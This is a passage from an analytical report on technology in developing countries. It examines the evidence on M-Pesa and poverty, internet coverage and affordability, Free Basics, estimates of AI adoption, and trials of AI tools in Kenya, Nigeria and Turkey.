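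Suri and Jack tested whether M-Pesa made families less poor in the long run, beyond helping them through a bad month. They used a survey that began with 3,000 households in 2008 and, after dropping Nairobi, followed up with 1,608 of them in 2014. They measured how many agents had opened near each household rather than comparing users with non-users, because the first users were already better off. M-Pesa is much more useful to a household with an agent nearby, and most households have little influence over whether a local shopkeeper becomes one.

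Their main equation was

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta A_{ij} + \phi X_{ij} + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is an outcome in 2014, such as consumption, for household $i$ in location $j$. $\Delta A_{ij}$ is the increase between 2008 and 2010 in the number of agents within one kilometre, and $X_{ij}$ covers the age and sex of the head of the household. The term $\gamma_j$ absorbs whatever all households in a location have in common, so the equation compares households in the same area of roughly 3,000 homes. The number they wanted was $\beta$, the difference in the outcome for each additional agent.

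This works only if agents didn't open where people were going to prosper anyway. Suri and Jack found that growth in agents was not systematically related to households' characteristics in 2008. In a separate rural survey from before the launch, places that later gained many agents had similar food consumption to other places and had coped similarly with shocks. Suri and Jack left out growth in agents after 2010, when new rules let banks compete and companies probably began choosing locations more strategically.

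Each additional mobile money agent was associated with 1.2 percent higher consumption per person and a 0.7 percentage point lower rate of extreme poverty, defined as consumption below $1.25 a day. The extreme poverty rate across the whole sample was 43.3 percent. The effects were more than twice as large in households headed by women, where having six additional agents rather than none raised consumption by 18.5 percent and lowered the extreme poverty rate by 9.2 percentage points.

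In a famous estimate, Suri and Jack calculated that M-Pesa lifted at least 194,000 households out of extreme poverty and moved 185,000 women into business or retail as their main occupation. They applied the effect of an agent to the average growth in agents and scaled the result up to the country. They describe the 194,000 as 2 percent of Kenyan households, but it is almost 4 percent of the 5 million households they say the country has.

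The poverty figures compare households' circumstances in 2014. When the economists instead measured the change in each household's consumption since 2008, they found no gain on average. Households headed by women still gained about 8.5 percent for six additional agents, while the estimate for those headed by men was slightly negative. Comparing changes could miss some early benefits, because the first survey took place more than a year after M-Pesa's launch. The evidence of a gain is still considerably stronger for households headed by women than for the country as a whole.

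### The case against the 194,000 figure

The best-known critics, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, argue in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019) that agents go where customers have money, so prosperity could attract agents rather than result from them. Suri and Jack's checks make this less likely but don't rule it out. Within the same location, a busy crossroads might attract more new agents and better business than a quiet lane, and the equation wouldn't separate the effect of the agents from that of the crossroads. The critics also say the study had no control group, which seems wrong, because it compares households that saw growth in agents with the 55 percent that saw none.

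Their argument about displacement is a stronger objection to the national figure. If M-Pesa helps a woman open a vegetable stall, some of her customers will probably come from existing stalls. Suri and Jack would count her higher income as a gain. If the woman who lost those customers lived further from an agent, she would be in the comparison group, and her loss would make the benefit look bigger. Applying the difference between the two groups to all of Kenya could then overstate how many households escaped poverty.

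Bateman and colleagues also point out that about 46 percent of small Kenyan businesses close within a year. This weakens Suri and Jack's finding less than it seems to, because they measured consumption several years after the first agents arrived. Any business that had failed by then would already have lowered the average.

The critics' objection about debt is harder to dismiss. M-Shwari, a banking service that works through M-Pesa, offers loans in a few taps and had more than 15 million accounts when the critics wrote. Some young Kenyans borrow to gamble. A family that spends borrowed money looks better off in a consumption survey until it has to repay the loan.

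M-Pesa also helps most when people have relatives with money to send. Suri and Jack accept that transfers might explain some of the higher consumption. A household without better-off relatives could miss out on the benefit even if it lives next door to an agent.

The critics note that organisations promoting mobile money, including the Gates Foundation, funded the research. They suggest that this might have biased the results but offer no direct evidence that it did. Suri and Jack do not appear to have published a reply to this critique. In an exchange with earlier critics, Jack and Suri (2012) wrote that poor people had been slower to adopt M-Pesa but that the data did not show M-Pesa hurting them.

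There is some support from other countries. The Gates Foundation's research summary *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poverty* (2021) reports that mobile money increased the value of money sent home in Bangladesh by 28 percent. M-Pesa fairly clearly made it easier for families to help each other, and it likely raised living standards in many households headed by women. The 194,000 figure is a rough estimate that could easily be too high.

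### Who controls Kenya's mobile money

Safaricom had 69.8 percent of Kenya's mobile subscriptions and 88.8 percent of its mobile money accounts in June 2026, according to Techweez's *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 54 Million as M-Pesa Holds 88.8% Share* (2026). A payment service can become something like a natural monopoly, even though a phone tower isn't one in the way a power line is. People join the service that their relatives, customers and local shops already use, and agents prefer the one with the most customers.

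Kenyan regulators tried to make it easier to compete. In 2010, the central bank let banks recruit their own agents. In 2014, after the competition authority took up a complaint from the rival operator Airtel, Safaricom opened its agent network to other companies. Since 2018, customers have been able to send money directly between operators' services. In principle, this removes the main reason to choose M-Pesa just because everyone else has it. Safaricom's share in 2026 suggests that habit, brand and its very large agent network still matter a lot.

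Safaricom, the company that runs M-Pesa, is only partly Kenyan-owned. As of 2018, according to Bateman and colleagues, Vodafone owned 40 percent of it and the Kenyan government 35 percent, with smaller, mainly foreign investors holding the rest. These critics call M-Pesa "digital mining" because fees from poor people's payments end up as dividends for shareholders abroad. The government also gets a large share of the dividends, which could make it less eager to limit Safaricom's dominance, as a regulator is supposed to do.

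Kenya still has power over Safaricom despite the company's foreign ownership. Safaricom needs a national licence, and Developing Telecoms reports that it has received a 25-year one. In 2018 the government moved to tax mobile money to help pay for health care, over Safaricom's objections. Techweez reported that in September 2026 Kenya's High Court ruled that the sale of a stake in the company to Vodacom, Vodafone's South African subsidiary, was unlawful. A government with this much power over an operator can abuse it, for example by ordering a network shutdown, but Kenyans can at least object through courts and elections.

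African regulators have limited influence over the companies that make the technology. African operators buy most of their network equipment from a few foreign firms, such as Huawei in China and Ericsson in Sweden, and most smartphones run Google's Android. In 2019, American trade restrictions that no African regulator could reverse stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones, including those sold in Africa.

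So far, this dependence has mattered less for phones than one might expect. Operators can choose between suppliers, and installed equipment normally keeps working after a dispute with its maker. M-Pesa's original service ran over text messages on the simplest handsets, so a change to Android couldn't disable it. That protection may weaken as customers switch to apps. The number of mobile money agents fell by 5.6 percent in one quarter of 2026. Techweez attributes this partly to people making more payments without visiting an agent.

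### Why phones did better than the grid

People could benefit from phones and M-Pesa almost immediately because these gave them a cheaper way to do things they already had good reason to do. A trader in Niger already knew which prices she needed, and workers in Nairobi were already sending money home by bus. By contrast, many families in Busia and Siaya had little to plug in when they got an electricity connection.

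Mobile phones and mobile money also needed little else to be useful. Anyone who could talk could make a call, and M-Pesa worked on a phone that most households already owned or could borrow. M-Pesa mainly lacked a network of agents, which Safaricom had a commercial reason to build. A shortage of agents can still be an obstacle elsewhere. In Niger, half of households were willing to pay to send money by phone, but according to the Gates Foundation there were too few agents to serve them.

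Finally, the company that ran the service had its towers, its licence and nearly all its customers in Kenya, so a Kenyan regulator could change the terms on which it did business. Anyone who expects AI to allow similar leapfrogging should check whether these conditions hold for AI, especially whether national regulators would have this power over the companies that provide it.

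## Internet access: undersea cables, unused coverage and Facebook's Free Basics

M-Pesa's customers needed only text messages, but using websites and apps requires an internet connection, usually to computers in richer countries. Until 2009, Kenya and Tanzania had no undersea cable and sent traffic abroad by satellite, which was slow and expensive. Over the next few years, phone companies and other investors laid fibre-optic cables down both sides of Africa. Operators could then sell faster and cheaper internet to anyone their land networks reached.

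### Jobs near the new cables

An undersea cable speeds up the internet inland only where it joins a backbone, the network of long-distance land cables that carries data between towns. Many African countries had already built part of their backbone when the undersea cables arrived. Hjort and Poulsen (2019), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, compared people within about 500 metres of the backbone with people further away in the same country. Once a cable landed, people near the backbone could get much faster internet, while little changed for those further away.

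Their method was difference-in-differences, which Burlig and Preonas also used to compare Indian districts. In its simplest form, the effect is

$$\beta = (E^{C}_{1}-E^{C}_{0})-(E^{U}_{1}-E^{U}_{0})$$

where $E$ is the share of people with a job, $C$ and $U$ stand for connected and unconnected places, and 0 and 1 for before and after the cable. Suppose employment rises from 60 to 66 percent in connected places and from 60 to 62 percent elsewhere. The estimated effect is then 4 percentage points. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that affected the whole country, such as a boom in export prices.

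Using three sets of survey data covering 12 countries, Hjort and Poulsen found that employment in connected places rose by 3.1 to 13.2 percent, depending on the data. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations. People with less schooling also became more likely to work, and their gains depended less on skilled jobs. Hjort and Poulsen found little sign that connected places had taken jobs from other places. In some countries, they also found more new firms, higher productivity and more exports.

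These results may not hold up. In a 2024 comment, the researcher David Roodman traced them largely to errors in the map coordinates and to the choice of a 500-metre zone. He argued that the zone had no clear technical basis and that nearly all the data were too imprecise for a zone that narrow. One of the surveys, for example, deliberately shifts the recorded location of rural communities by up to 5 kilometres to protect privacy, so its data can't show who lived within 500 metres of a cable.

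The evidence that internet access creates jobs goes beyond this one study. *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries* (Hjort and Tian, 2025) reviewed 153 studies and found sizable economic effects in many settings, though not all. One of these studies, Chiplunkar and Goldberg (2022), covered 14 low- and middle-income countries as operators upgraded to 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use. Operators expanded 3G more slowly in places with a lot of lightning, so the economists could separate the effect of 3G from that of local prosperity. They found that a 10 percentage point increase in coverage raised employment by 2.1 points. Their method has a similar weakness to using steep land to study electricity, because lightning also damages power lines.

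Blumenstock and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by choosing at random which rural places in the Philippines got a new mobile tower. They found large economic benefits, especially for the self-employed and for people who migrated for work. The towers brought phone calls as well as the internet, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the internet.

Skilled workers often gain the most from internet access. In Rwanda, Caldarola and colleagues (2023) found that 3G increased both skilled and unskilled employment, but skilled employment grew faster, though from a small base. Poliquin (2021) found that broadband in Brazil raised wages by 2.2 percent on average and by more for senior employees. These gains are useful but not transformative. Hjort and Tian point out that economic growth in much of the developing world sped up in the 1980s and 1990s, before many people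 there were online.

### Why people within range of a signal stay offline

The coverage gap is the share of people who live outside the range of a mobile broadband network. The usage gap is the share who live within range but don't use mobile internet. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimates both. The African figures below come from its report *The Mobile Economy Africa 2026* (2026) and the others from *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025).

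| Share of population, 2024 | Use mobile internet | Usage gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| North America | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| South Asia | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Africa | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa only | 25% | 65% | 10% |

In Africa, the usage gap is seven times the size of the coverage gap. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026) reports a later GSMA estimate that mobile internet covers 92 percent of the population but only 28 percent use it.

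Operators in Africa have extended mobile internet coverage much faster than people have come online. The share of people without coverage fell from 41 percent in 2015 to 9 percent in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, while the usage gap, the share who have coverage but don't use it, grew by nearly 20 percentage points. Coverage therefore rose by 32 points, but use rose by only about 12. On recent trends, GSMA expects the usage gap in sub-Saharan Africa to take more than 30 years to close.

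GSMA counts only people who go online on their own device, over 3G or better. Another 9 percent of the world's population uses the internet on a shared or borrowed device. Even so, the usage gap is very large. Kenya has far more mobile subscriptions than people, yet about 40 million Kenyans were in the gap in 2024.

The biggest obstacle is getting a phone. Worldwide, 68 percent of people in the usage gap don't own any mobile phone, according to the affordability section of GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*. In the median low- or middle-income country, the cheapest new handset that can go online cost about 54 dollars in 2024, or 16 percent of average monthly income. That is within the 15 to 20 percent GSMA considers affordable, but most people in an unequal country earn less than the average. Women in these countries are 14 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone.

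GSMA estimates that up to 1.6 billion people, about half of those who have mobile internet coverage but don't use it, could afford a 30-dollar handset. Not all of them would buy one. In the Kenyan electricity experiment, fewer than a quarter of households paid for a connection when offered a 57 percent discount.

African governments could lower the price of handsets by cutting taxes. GSMA calculates that they collected 20 billion dollars in sales taxes and import duties on handsets in 2025, and reports that adoption rose quickly where governments reduced these taxes. GSMA's members would profit from tax cuts, though, and governments would need to replace the lost revenue. Taxes are also only part of the price, and GSMA (2026) warned in September that the cost of smartphone components was soaring.

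Even people who can afford a phone may lack the skills or language to use the internet. Unlike a phone call, most websites require reading, often in a second language. Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, most of which are barely represented on the web. People also need to know how to search and recognise scams. Someone who has never used the internet may not see why it is worth several days' pay.

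### What data costs, and a puzzling statistic

In November 2026, ITU estimated that 93 percent of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. 5G, the newest type of mobile network, covered 86 percent of people in high-income countries and 4 percent in low-income countries. The price of data probably matters more than 5G coverage, since a rural clinic hardly needs 5G to send a typed question to an AI assistant. In the least developed countries, a United Nations list that overlaps heavily with the low-income group, the median price of a basic monthly data package was 6.1 percent of average income, compared with the usual target of 2 percent. Mobile broadband subscribers in low-income countries used an average of 3.4 gigabytes a month, about a sixth of the average in high-income countries.

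Differences between ITU's yearly editions don't reliably show how internet use in low-income countries has changed. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put use at 23 percent, nine percentage points below the figure a year later. The edition before that, ITU's *Internet use continues to grow, but universality remains elusive* (2024), had put it at 27 percent, and internet use almost certainly didn't fall by four points and then jump by nine.

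These figures are estimates, and ITU also revises them for past years. ITU (2025) explains that relatively few countries run household surveys on internet use, so it fills the gaps with models based on data such as subscriptions, prices and incomes, then projects the current year from past growth. In its 2024 edition, ITU estimated internet use in the least developed countries at 35 percent. In the 2025 edition, it reported a year of growth but put the figure at 34 percent, so it must have lowered its estimate for 2024.

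ITU estimated that internet use in the least developed countries grew by 7.4 percent in 2025. At that rate, use in low-income countries would have risen from 23 percent to about 25 percent in a year. Changes in the list of low-income countries could explain a little more. Togo left the list in July 2026, which the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) attributes mainly to a census that lowered its population and so raised its income per person. But Togo has fewer than ten million people, too few to change the average much. Ethiopia, with about 130 million, was temporarily unclassified in the Bank's 2026 fiscal year, according to Trinity College Dublin's *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26*. If about a fifth of Ethiopians are online, leaving them out of a group of roughly 750 million people would raise the average by about one percentage point.

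The remaining six points or so, or 45 million people, most likely come from revised estimates. That would fit with ITU raising its world total for 2025 from 6 billion internet users to 6.1 billion. Internet use in low-income countries is probably growing by a couple of percentage points a year, but its exact level is unknown.

### Free Basics in India

Facebook, now called Meta, offered some internet access without data charges. In 2013 it started a project called Internet.org, and the next year it launched a free app with a phone company in Zambia. It brought the service to India in February 2015 through the operator Reliance Communications and soon renamed it Free Basics. Subscribers could open a few dozen simplified sites for free, including news, health advice, job listings and Facebook itself, but had to buy data to use the rest of the internet.

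This is an example of zero-rating, in which an operator doesn't charge for the data that particular services use. Facebook said it didn't pay the operators for this data. The operators gave it away hoping that people would like the internet enough to buy more.

At first, Facebook and its partners chose the sites. After Indian critics objected, Facebook opened the service in May 2015 to any site that met its technical rules. These excluded video and internet calls because they use a lot of data. Facebook still wrote the rules and reviewed the applications. The traffic also passed through Facebook's servers, so the company could see which sites people visited.

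In December 2015, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether to let operators charge different prices for different content. Facebook urged its users to send the regulator a ready-made message supporting Free Basics. The regulator received about 2.4 million responses, roughly 1.9 million of them from campaigns of this kind. It complained that most of these messages didn't answer its questions and that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll".

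Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, compared Free Basics to a public library, which is useful even though it doesn't have every book. He said that half of the people who first came online through the service were paying for full internet access within 30 days. Without a limited service like this, someone who couldn't afford any data might have no internet access at all.

Opponents of Free Basics appealed to net neutrality, the principle that operators should treat all internet traffic alike. If one job site is free and its competitor costs money, poor users will choose the free one even if it is worse. A new Indian company would then need Facebook's approval to compete on equal terms. Critics also pointed out that operators could help poor people without choosing sites for them, for example by giving everyone a small amount of data to use as they liked.

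Much of the disagreement was about whether free sites would lead people to the full internet. Zuckerberg's figure doesn't settle this, because some of those people would have bought data anyway. The Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition that campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed mobile internet users in eight developing countries in 2016. It found that 88 percent of those who used zero-rated services had been online before doing so. This suggests that zero-rating mostly saved existing users money, though it may also have helped a smaller group get online.

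On 8 February 2016, India's telecom regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content, with an exception for emergencies. It reasoned that most Indians were not yet online, so whoever chose the free sites would shape their experience of the internet. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

The ban doesn't seem to have kept poor Indians offline. In September 2016, a new operator called Jio began giving away data for the whole internet and later sold it very cheaply, and its competitors had to cut their prices. Jio's owner, the conglomerate Reliance Industries, had spent billions of dollars on the network. Few low-income countries could attract an investment like that, so a similar ban might do their citizens more harm.

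Facebook had more success in Africa, where it offered Free Basics in about 30 countries by 2019, according to *Access Granted* (Nothias, 2020). In 2017, researchers with Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and translators, tested the app in six countries, including Ghana and Kenya. They found that it served local languages poorly and that many of the sites it offered came from American and British organisations.

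India could stop Free Basics because Facebook needed local operators to provide the free data. Those operators held Indian licences, so the regulator could make rules for them rather than for Facebook. The regulator would have much less leverage over a foreign service that people reach with data they have paid for, as they usually do with AI assistants. India also had hundreds of millions of potential customers, an organised campaign for net neutrality and software companies that didn't want to compete with free rivals. A small country with the same legal power might have found it harder to refuse Free Basics.

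### Who owns the cables, and how they broke in 2024

Phone companies built most of the older cables to Africa, usually through consortiums whose members shared the cost and the capacity. African operators belonged to many of these groups, and the Kenyan government helped start one to link Mombasa with the United Arab Emirates.

American internet companies have since become much more important. Google owns Equiano, which runs from Portugal down Africa's west coast to South Africa. Meta is the best-known member of the consortium behind 2Africa, a cable of about 45,000 kilometres around the continent. The consortium, which also includes Vodafone, Orange, China Mobile, Telecom Egypt and two African network companies, finished the core system in November 2025. GSMA expects 2Africa to increase Africa's international capacity significantly.

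Google and Meta have good commercial reasons to build cables, since their own services produce a large share of the traffic. African operators get capacity they might have struggled to finance themselves, but the owners decide where a cable lands, how much capacity to sell and at what price. Governments keep some control because a cable can't come ashore without their permission, and the local companies that run the landing stations need licences. This power is greatest before the cable is built, because a country that already depends on a cable is unlikely to disconnect it over a dispute about prices.

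Three accidents in 2024 showed how much the choice of undersea cable routes matters. In one of them, in February, a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement hit the cargo ship *Rubymar* in the Red Sea. The drifting ship's anchor probably cut the three cables that failed there a few days later. Repairs took months, partly because crews needed permission to work in waters claimed by rival Yemeni authorities.

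On 14 March, four cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire, probably because of a landslide on the seabed. The failures disrupted the internet in about a dozen countries. Microsoft reported problems with its cloud services in Africa, so even offices far from the coast could lose software they used every day. In May, two more cables failed off the coast of South Africa, which slowed or cut connections in much of East Africa.

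A country with several cables can still lose most of its capacity if they run close together. All four cables that failed in March passed through the same stretch of sea. Google's Equiano cable followed a different route and kept working, so operators moved traffic onto it. Equiano made West Africa's internet more reliable but also more dependent on Google.

Repairs depended on foreign companies too. Only one cable repair ship, the French-owned *Léon Thévenin*, had a permanent base in sub-Saharan Africa. Repairing the West African cables took several weeks. African regulators could press their operators to buy capacity on other routes, but they couldn't make the ship arrive sooner.

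### Keeping traffic within the country

Countries can reduce this dependence by keeping more traffic at home. At an internet exchange point, local networks pass data directly to one another instead of sending it through Europe and back. The Internet Society's *Anchoring the African Internet Ecosystem* (2020) reported that Kenya and Nigeria had increased the share of traffic they handled locally from about 30 percent in 2012 to 70 percent in 2020. Much of the increase came from Google, Facebook and other foreign companies putting copies of popular material on servers in those countries.

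Someone in Nairobi can watch a popular video from a nearby server, which is faster and cheaper than fetching it from Europe. The video may keep playing even when an undersea cable is down. But the foreign company that runs the video service still decides which videos to recommend and which to remove.

Storing content locally is less useful for AI assistants. Thousands of people can watch the same stored video, but an assistant writes a new answer to almost every question. If no data centre nearby runs the model, each request has to travel abroad and back.

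## Who uses AI assistants and what trials in poorer countries found

Nobody has a full count of who uses AI assistants, because the companies that run them publish little about individual countries and few poor countries survey their citizens about AI. The most regular estimates come from Microsoft, which makes its own assistant, Copilot. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South.

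A country can build AI without being one of its heaviest users. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked 21st in AI use at 31.3 percent, less than half the United Arab Emirates' 70.1 percent. Kenya was at 8.7 percent, and Cambodia was last at 5.7 percent.

### From Windows computers to national estimates

Windows computers send Microsoft diagnostic data, known as telemetry, unless their owners opt out. The data show whether someone visited ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek or any of 16 other AI services. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft turns these visits into national figures. In simplified form, the calculation is

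$$D = u\,d, \qquad M = m\,D, \qquad S = D + M - DM$$

where $u$ is the share of Windows users who use AI, $d$ is a factor for how common computers are, and $m$ is the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. $D$ and $M$ are the estimated shares of people who use AI on computers and on phones. The published figure is $S$, and subtracting $DM$ avoids counting people twice if they use both.

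Suppose a fifth of a country's Windows users use AI, $d$ is 0.25, and mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic. The desktop share is then 5 percent, the mobile share 7.5 percent and the total 12.1 percent. More than half of the total depends on the assumption that AI use divides between phones and computers as other web use does. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to check. It matters most in poor countries, where many people have a phone and no computer.

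The computer factor has a similar problem. Microsoft's scale starts at 0.1 for the country with the fewest computers per person, so a country where one adult in a hundred had a computer would still get at least 0.1. Misra and colleagues added this minimum because the estimates for such countries could otherwise be unrealistically low. They may be right, but the figures for the poorest countries then depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

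Many of those countries don't have their own figure. Where Microsoft has too little data, it gives neighbouring countries the same figure. Eight East African countries, including Ethiopia and Uganda, share a figure of 7.6 percent, and twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Niger, share one of 10.1 percent. Taken literally, this would mean that people in Niger use AI more than Kenyans do, although Niger's income per person is about a third of Kenya's.

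Microsoft moves its estimate towards the world average where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe. If Europeans use AI more than average, this makes the Global North's figure too low. The minimum for computers probably makes the poorest countries' figures too high, so the real gap could be wider than the published one.

### A growing gap and a steady ratio

The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported the second-quarter figures that Microsoft published in September 2026. The last two columns of the table below show the difference and the ratio between the regions.

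| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes AI use as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points. In the first quarter, use rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South. Because the South started lower, the relative growth rates were closer, at 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the second quarter, both were about 5 percent.

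If the ratio stays steady, the gap in points will keep growing as long as use rises in both regions, until the North starts to run out of new users. A wider gap therefore doesn't clearly mean that the South is falling further behind. If the South kept gaining 0.8 points a quarter, it would take about two more years to reach 22.9 percent, the North's level in the first half of 2025. It would then be roughly three years behind the North, a short delay compared with electricity. However, the figure for the Global South includes much of Latin America, and low-income countries are further behind.

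### How much of the gap is connectivity

Microsoft also reports the share of people in each region who use the internet. Dividing AI use by internet use gives a rough estimate of AI use among people who are online.

| | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Use AI, among people online | 30.5% | 23.4% | 1.30 |

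If as many people were online in the South as in the North, and the newly connected used AI as much as those already online, AI use in the South would rise to 21.1 percent. The gap would shrink from 12.1 percentage points to 6.4, so connectivity accounts for a little under half of it. This estimate is approximate because the internet figures date from 2024 and cover all ages. It is also probably too high, since people still offline tend to have less money and schooling than those online and would be less likely to use AI if they got a connection.

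Misra and colleagues give connectivity a bigger role. In mid-2025, in the 15 countries with the lowest internet use among those with enough data for their own estimate, an average of 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent in the other countries. In Zambia, 12 percent of the working-age population used AI, but 34 percent of those online did. The researchers concluded that the main barrier was access rather than a lack of demand.

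This conclusion has two problems. When only a third of a country is online, the people online are mostly better off and better educated, and would be likely to use AI anywhere. Dividing by a small number also magnifies any error in the original estimate. In Burundi, which has only a regional figure, the same calculation implies that 55 percent of people online use AI, more than in Norway. Misra and colleagues left such countries out of the comparison, but the minimum for computers could also inflate the figures for some of the 15.

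People in high-income countries are about three times as likely to be online as people in low-income countries. Among internet users, those in high-income countries were about 35 times as likely to use ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's April 2025 figures. If that is right, connectivity explains only a minor part of the gap in ChatGPT use for the poorest countries.

Some of this disagreement comes from counting different services. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese assistant, is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, and figures for ChatGPT alone leave it out. But Microsoft's estimate for Kenya in mid-2025, 22 percent of people online, is more than four times the World Bank's average for lower-middle-income countries, and DeepSeek is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The true level of use is probably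 somewhere between the two sets of estimates, and surveys asking people whether they use AI would help more than adjusting the telemetry again.

Internet access is not the only thing that affects how many people use AI. Nearly all South Koreans were already online, yet the share using AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 percent in early 2026. Microsoft attributes the early part of this rise to government policy, a fashion for AI-generated pictures, and models that had become much better at Korean. On a Korean university entrance exam, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 16 to 100 in three generations. Models have not yet improved this much in many African languages.

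### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures add

Anthropic publishes figures on use of its assistant, Claude, relative to each country's population. The blog Under Development reports that Singapore uses Claude about 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. The average Singaporean therefore uses it about 17 times as much as the average Indian and 23 times as much as the average Nigerian.

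By Microsoft's count, Singaporeans are only about four times as likely as Indians to use AI at all, and six times as likely as people in Nigeria's region. Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, whereas Microsoft counts how many people use any AI assistant, so a programmer who works with Claude all day and a student who asks one question a week count equally in Microsoft's figures. The difference between the two companies' figures suggests that the amount of use varies more between countries than the share of people who use AI, as Comin and Mestieri found for older technologies. Part of the difference could be specific to Claude, which is popular with programmers and less well known among students and casual users.

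OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But a country that starts with very few users can have a high growth rate while adding few people. If use rises from 1 percent to 3 percent of people in one country and from 25 percent to 35 percent in another, use has tripled in the first and grown by only 40 percent in the second, yet the second has gained five times as many users per head.

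### Business advice in Kenya

User counts don't show whether AI helps people, so several research teams have run trials. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. The researchers randomly gave some owners an AI mentor, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered questions over WhatsApp. They gave the others a standard business guide, and tracked both groups' revenues and profits for about five months.

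On average, the AI mentor made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15 percent better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. If each group made up half the sample, the average effect would be a gain of 3 or 4 percent, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

Otis and colleagues have offered more than one explanation. An early version of the paper suggested that struggling owners asked about harder problems. Later analysis pointed to how owners chose among the AI's suggestions and acted on them. A chatbot can list ten ways to increase sales, but an owner who can't tell which suit her shop might cut her prices and lose money. Results for subgroups are less reliable than averages, but if this one is right, AI advice helps owners more when they have better business judgement, and the owners who most need advice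 have the least judgement.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and Turkey

Students in Benin City, Nigeria, gained much more from AI. The World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) studied a six-week after-school programme for students in their first year of senior secondary school. They practised English with Microsoft Copilot in computer labs while teachers guided the sessions. The programme's students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than a randomly assigned control group, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. On the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher.

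De Simone and colleagues equate the gain to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. This implies that an ordinary year adds only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the comparison reflects how little students normally learn as well as how much they learned from the programme. The control group had no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of AI, a supervising teacher and many additional hours of English. It can't show what the teacher and the hours would have achieved without the AI.

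All kinds of students benefited, but the gains were largest for girls and for students who started with better marks. The larger gains for stronger students resemble the pattern among Kenyan businesses, although in Nigeria the weaker students still gained.

How students use the AI also matters. In a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave one group an ordinary chatbot for maths practice and another group a version that teachers had designed to give hints instead of answers. Both groups solved more practice problems than students without AI. In an exam without AI afterwards, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had never had one, while the group with hints did about as well as those who had never had one. The students in Benin City had teachers in the room, which may have stopped them from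 copying answers.

### Clinical decision support at Penda Health

In the 2025 study of AI Consult at Penda Health, which covered nearly 40,000 patient visits in 15 Nairobi clinics, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors than those without it. The tool checked clinicians' notes at several points in a visit and displayed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. Independent doctors reviewed the records of more than 5,000 visits to count the errors.

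Fewer errors may not make patients healthier. When Penda followed up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most patients at a primary clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real benefit is hard to detect. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 24,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference this small. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study and had an interest in a good result.

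To encourage clinicians to use the tool, Penda trained them, measured whether they acted on its warnings and talked to those who didn't. During this period, roughly 20 percent of visits in the AI group ended with an unresolved red warning, compared with about 40 percent in the other group, where the system checked the notes without showing clinicians the result. Penda also had reliable enough power, computers and electronic records for the tool to work.

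### The case that AI lets countries leapfrog

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that AI is most valuable where experts are scarcest. A tool that reads X-rays might save some time in a city with fifty radiologists, but it can provide a new service in a district with none. The World Bank writes that AI can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, because training a new generation of specialists takes decades.

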